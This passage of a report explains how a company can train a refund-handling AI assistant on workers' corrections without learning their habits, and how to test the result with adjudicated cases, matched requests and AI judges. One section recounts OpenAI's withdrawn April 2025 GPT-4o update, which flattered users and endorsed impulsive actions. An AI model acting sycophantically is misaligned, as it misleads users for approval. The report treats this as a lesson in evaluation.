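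They take the right answer from customers' later experience. This would be a mistake for refunds, because customers nearly always prefer to get their money back, and the weights would shift towards the most generous workers. The company would have to use adjudicated answers instead. The weights would then reward accuracy, unlike weights based on how predictable a worker is.

Both theories also assume that people act separately and care about their influence, but most support agents care little about theirs. If a manager tells a whole site to refuse refunds, the workers act together, and they determine the median once they are more than half of the people counted. Taking each site's median first would prevent a large site from dominating, but it would still fail if two of the three sites shared the habit. Park, Liu and colleagues propose charging people amounts designed to make honesty their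 best choice, but an employer could hardly fine its staff for their opinions.

### Records and treatments

When a worker corrects a draft, software can record the details these methods need, which nobody can reliably reconstruct later. Each record should include a worker code that stays the same over time, the worker's site, the time, and the version of the rule that applied. It should also include the exact draft, the version of the AI system that wrote it, and whether the worker decided before seeing the draft. The codes can hide workers' names from the engineers.

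| Source of inconsistency | Treatment | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Combine independent judgments with Dawid–Skene, or collect more corrections | Worker, draft shown |
| A careless worker | Measure accuracy on reference cases, then reduce the worker's weight | Worker, time, draft shown |
| A worker's severity | Estimate the leaning from overlap and reference cases, and adjust decisions but not wording | Worker, site, rule version |
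| A habit at one site | Cap the site's weight until reference cases show whether the habit is wrong, then relabel or exclude | Site, rule version |
| A habit at most sites | Have experts relabel the cases, and don't rely on votes | Site, rule version |
| A withdrawn rule | Exclude or relabel the affected corrections before anything else | Rule version, time |
| Drift | Estimate reliability separately for each period | Worker, site, time |
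| Influence of the AI's draft | Give more weight to decisions made before seeing the draft | Draft shown and when, worker |
| Several acceptable answers | Train on the spread, and leave ties out of preference pairs | Worker, rule version |
| Deliberate exaggeration | Remove the incentive, then use medians or caps | Worker, site, time |

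## Testing whether the model learned the standard or the workers' habits

Even carefully weighted corrections can teach a model the wrong rule, so the company has to test each retrained version before release. Workers' corrections can't serve as the answer key, because a model that had learned the workers' habits would score well on them.

### A test set that no correction has touched

The company should pick test cases at random from incoming requests and copy each one before the assistant or a worker answers it. Two experts then decide each case separately, using only the standard and the order record, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. Engineers keep these cases out of the training data, the prompts and the document search. They also keep the test cases separate from the reference cases used to measure workers' accuracy, because workers' results on the reference cases affect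 the training weights.

In most ordinary cases, the standard and the workers' habits lead to the same answer. Workers at every site refund an unopened kettle after five days, for example, so a model would pass that case whether it had learned the standard or a habit. The company should add cases where the standard and a suspected habit lead to different answers and, as with workers, report the model's accuracy for each rule.

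*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that overall scores can hide large disagreements about individual answers. In MultiPref, the public dataset of helpfulness judgments, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Six AI models still ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels. This was partly luck, since Jha calculates that switching groups would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten.

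The two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the comparisons, so hiring experts is not enough to settle an answer. They should disagree less about a written refund rule, but the company still needs the adjudicator.

The old and new versions should answer the same cases. Suppose that out of 400 cases, the new version gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 2.5 points. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

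### Matched cases

To find out whether the model treats customers differently by language, engineers can give it the same request in English and German and compare the decisions. They can also change only the product in the request, such as from a kettle to a toaster. Few assistants receive the name of the site that will check the draft, but if the software adds a site or queue code, engineers can change that too. Where the law or the standard differs between countries, the expected answers should also differ.

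If the company can't match cases and has to compare two separate groups, it needs a lot of them. With n cases in each group and a refund rate near p, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

when the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 400 cases in each group and p = 0.5, this is 9.9 percentage points. A difference of 5 points would require about 1,570 cases in each group.

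Matching makes the test more sensitive because both groups contain the same requests. If 400 requests each appear in both languages and the decision changes in 10% of the pairs, the test can detect a difference of about 4.4 points.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If 20 requests get a refund only in German and 20 only in English, the model is inconsistent but favours neither language. If all 40 get a refund only in German, it has probably learned Site C's habit. Engineers should also run each request twice unchanged, since some models give different answers to identical inputs.

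### Retraining without one site

Matched cases can reveal a difference between groups, but not which corrections caused it. To find the cause, engineers can retrain the model without one site's corrections and run both versions on the adjudicated cases. In the earlier example, leaving out Site C lowers the approval rate in the training data from 63% to 30%. With the DPO settings used there, ideal training would turn an assistant that nearly always refunds borderline requests into one that almost never does. Neither is right if the standard allows 40%, so someone has to compare the changed answers with the adjudicated ones:

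| All sites | Without Site C | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Site C's corrections taught the mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Site C's corrections supplied something the other sites lack |
| Wrong | Wrong | The mistake comes from elsewhere, or other sites share it |

Leaving out Site C also removes 55% of the corrections, and a smaller training set can change answers by itself. Engineers should train a third model after removing a random 55% of the corrections across all sites, and look for changes that occur only when Site C is missing.

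The closest precedent is an experiment on workers who write training examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a language model to answer questions or classify sentences written by some crowdworkers, then tested it on examples written by others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they left out five groups of five workers, one group at a time. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for only about half of the groups.

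Some workers may have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific worker's examples into the training data. If the questions were just hard, this should barely have helped. On two of the datasets, accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been missing something specific to that worker, such as their phrasing or favourite subjects. On the third and largest dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

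The model was small and dated from 2018, and the workers wrote whole questions, which reveal more of a person's style than a choice between a refund and store credit. Edited replies are closer to whole questions in this respect. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people supply the training and test examples, so the experts who write the answer key should not also correct drafts.

Leaving out one site won't reveal a habit that most sites share. If four of five equally busy sites share a habit, leaving out one of those four only lowers the habit's share of the corrections from 80% to 75%. Engineers should therefore leave out all the sites under one contractor together.

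Retraining once for each site is also expensive. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, offer a cheaper method that estimates the effect of each preference label on a reward model without retraining it. The estimate is

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where g is the slope of the model's error on a trusted set of cases, gᵢ is the slope of its error on label i, and H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the model's weights change. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted cases.

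The researchers flipped about 4% to 7% of 15,000 labels to favour long or flattering replies, and their method detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several statistical methods did. In the unaltered data, people checked 100 labels that the method had flagged and judged 47 wrong. Because the other 53 were not judged wrong, engineers should send flagged corrections to a reviewer instead of deleting them. They should also keep the trusted set used for flagging separate from the test set, because a test set used to choose training data no longer gives an independent result.

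### AI judges as raters

Experts can't read every reply, so many companies use an AI judge, a language model that scores replies or picks the better of two. An AI judge can be severe, inconsistent or biased, just as a human rater can. Its scoring can also change suddenly if somebody edits its prompt.

Jha tested three openly available models as judges on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Swapping the order of the two replies reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the verdict stayed the same on 47% of 500 comparisons. A company should therefore run each comparison in both orders, and repeat the anchor cases whenever it changes the judge, its prompt or its output format.

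*Voice conversations in retail and telecom.* Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained people. They scored AI voice agents in 242 customer conversations, 120 about retail orders and 122 about telecom problems. In this selection of the average scores, 1 is the best possible, and the human figures come from one of the three people:

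| What the score measures | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: risky actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Retail: the same | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Telecom: goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Retail: the same | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Telecom: efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Retail: the same | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

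The judges' scores were close to the human scores on efficiency but far from them on safety in telecom. All three people gave high safety scores there, between 0.79 and 1.00, so one unusual rater can't explain the gap. The judges were harsher on safety than the people were. The paper describes the people as stricter, but it defines a high score as safe behaviour. One likely cause of the gap is that the judges sometimes treated transferring a customer with a locked SIM card to a human as a failure to finish the task, when it is the correct action. A clearer rubric might fix this.

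Across ten measures, the human scores correlated with the judges' at 0.91 (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (GPT-5) in retail, but only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. One measure inflates the retail figures because it counts conversational turns and has values above 2, while the rest lie between 0 and 1. Without it, the published averages correlate at about 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecom.

Singh and colleagues suggest adjusting a judge's scores to the human scale separately for each measure. This makes sense where people agree, but it can't work for recovery from errors, where the three people counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns for the same telecom conversations under one setting of the voice agent. The study also compares only averages, so a judge could match the people overall and still misjudge individual conversations. One person's retail scores were identical under all three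 settings, so they add little independent evidence.

*Scoring contact-centre agents.* Some companies use AI judges to score their human agents too. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts with yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer. They changed one detail that should not affect the answer and counted how often the answer flipped. The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% for the best model to 13.0% for the worst. Averaged over the models, the rates for some of the details were:

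| Detail changed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Earlier coaching notes about the agent | 16.4% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| The agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Ethnicity, by name and language cues | 9.7% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Gender | 6.8% |

The researchers also ran unchanged transcripts several times to measure each model's randomness. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.4% of its answers when a detail changed and 1.3% when the transcript stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were about 11% and 9%, so much of its apparent bias could be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer to an identical transcript but changed 10.6% of its answers when a detail changed, so a judge can give repeatable answers and still be influenced by details that shouldn't matter.

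Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly, changing flip rates by between −4.2 and +0.3 points in eight models. Flip rates don't show who gains or loses, so a company also needs to check the direction of the flips. If it uses a judge to weight workers' corrections, it should hide each worker's name, site, past scores and coaching notes. Otherwise a poor reputation could lower the weight of a good correction.

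### When an AI judge filters corrections

A judge that can't recognise a good correction will remove it from the training data. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reported in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that this may happen often. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A larger and a smaller model then revised each answer, once with feedback describing the fix and once without. The researchers repeated the test with real feedback from 1,000 user conversations.

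Feedback helped both models fix more errors. The researchers then took the cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better:

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
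| Real, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so a failure did not always mean it chose the wrong answer. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to reward. Judges also did worse on errors they could not fix without feedback. When the larger model judged the smaller one's answers, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had fixed the same error unaided, but only 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

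The results for real conversations are less certain. Another AI model judged whether an answer had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real ones (0.24). The experiment also didn't train a model on the filtered answers.

In a feedback programme, a filter could discard the corrections that would teach the model the most. If it keeps only corrections that the judge prefers to the original draft, and the judge is right 54.6% of the time, it will discard 454 out of every 1,000 valid corrections of this kind. A worker who changes a refund decision after checking the courier's record has used a fact that the judge may not have. The filter should therefore receive the same records as the worker, plus the clause the worker relied on, and check only whether the reply applies that clause correctly. Reviewers should also check a random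 sample of the corrections it rejects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI had to withdraw even though it had passed most of its tests. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

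The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

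Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

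The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These ratings came from users, who have more reason than employees to reward flattery. But the trial measured much the same thing that the new signal had rewarded, and a company can easily repeat that mistake with its workers. If the workers accept more of a new version's drafts, the drafts may be better, or the model may have learned what the workers usually send.

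### Rules for release and rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers. The refund company could adopt similar rules, with limits that it sets before anyone sees the results:

| Check | Block the release if |
|---|---|
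| Adjudicated cases | Accuracy falls significantly, or the new version makes a serious mistake that the old one did not |
| Matched cases | Refund rates for the same requests differ by more than 5 points between languages or products |
| Retraining without a site | One site's corrections explain a repeated mistake |
| Expert testers | A tester objects in writing, and nobody independent of the launch has resolved the objection |

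The last rule matters because testers may notice a problem that no test measures yet. Their objection should also lead to a new test, so that catching the problem in the next version doesn't depend on the same person noticing it again.

The company can then send a random 5% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. It should name someone who can order a rollback without a meeting, and write down what would trigger a rollback. Engineers need to keep the old prompts, search models and documents as well as the old model, since any of these could be the cause of a problem. After a rollback, they should also mark the corrections that workers made to the faulty version's drafts, because those drafts will have influenced some of the corrected answers.

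After release, the company should watch outcomes that its workers don't score. Customer satisfaction is a poor choice because needless refunds can raise it. Successful appeals can reveal wrongful refusals, and support tickets can show whether problems are becoming more common. To find wrongful refunds, software can compare each payment with the courier's delivery date and flag any outside the 30 days that have no recorded fault or exception.

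Changes in rare outcomes take longer to detect. If 2% of customers normally complain, the company needs about 3,800 customers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Until it has that many, an outside expert can review a random sample of the new version's decisions each week.
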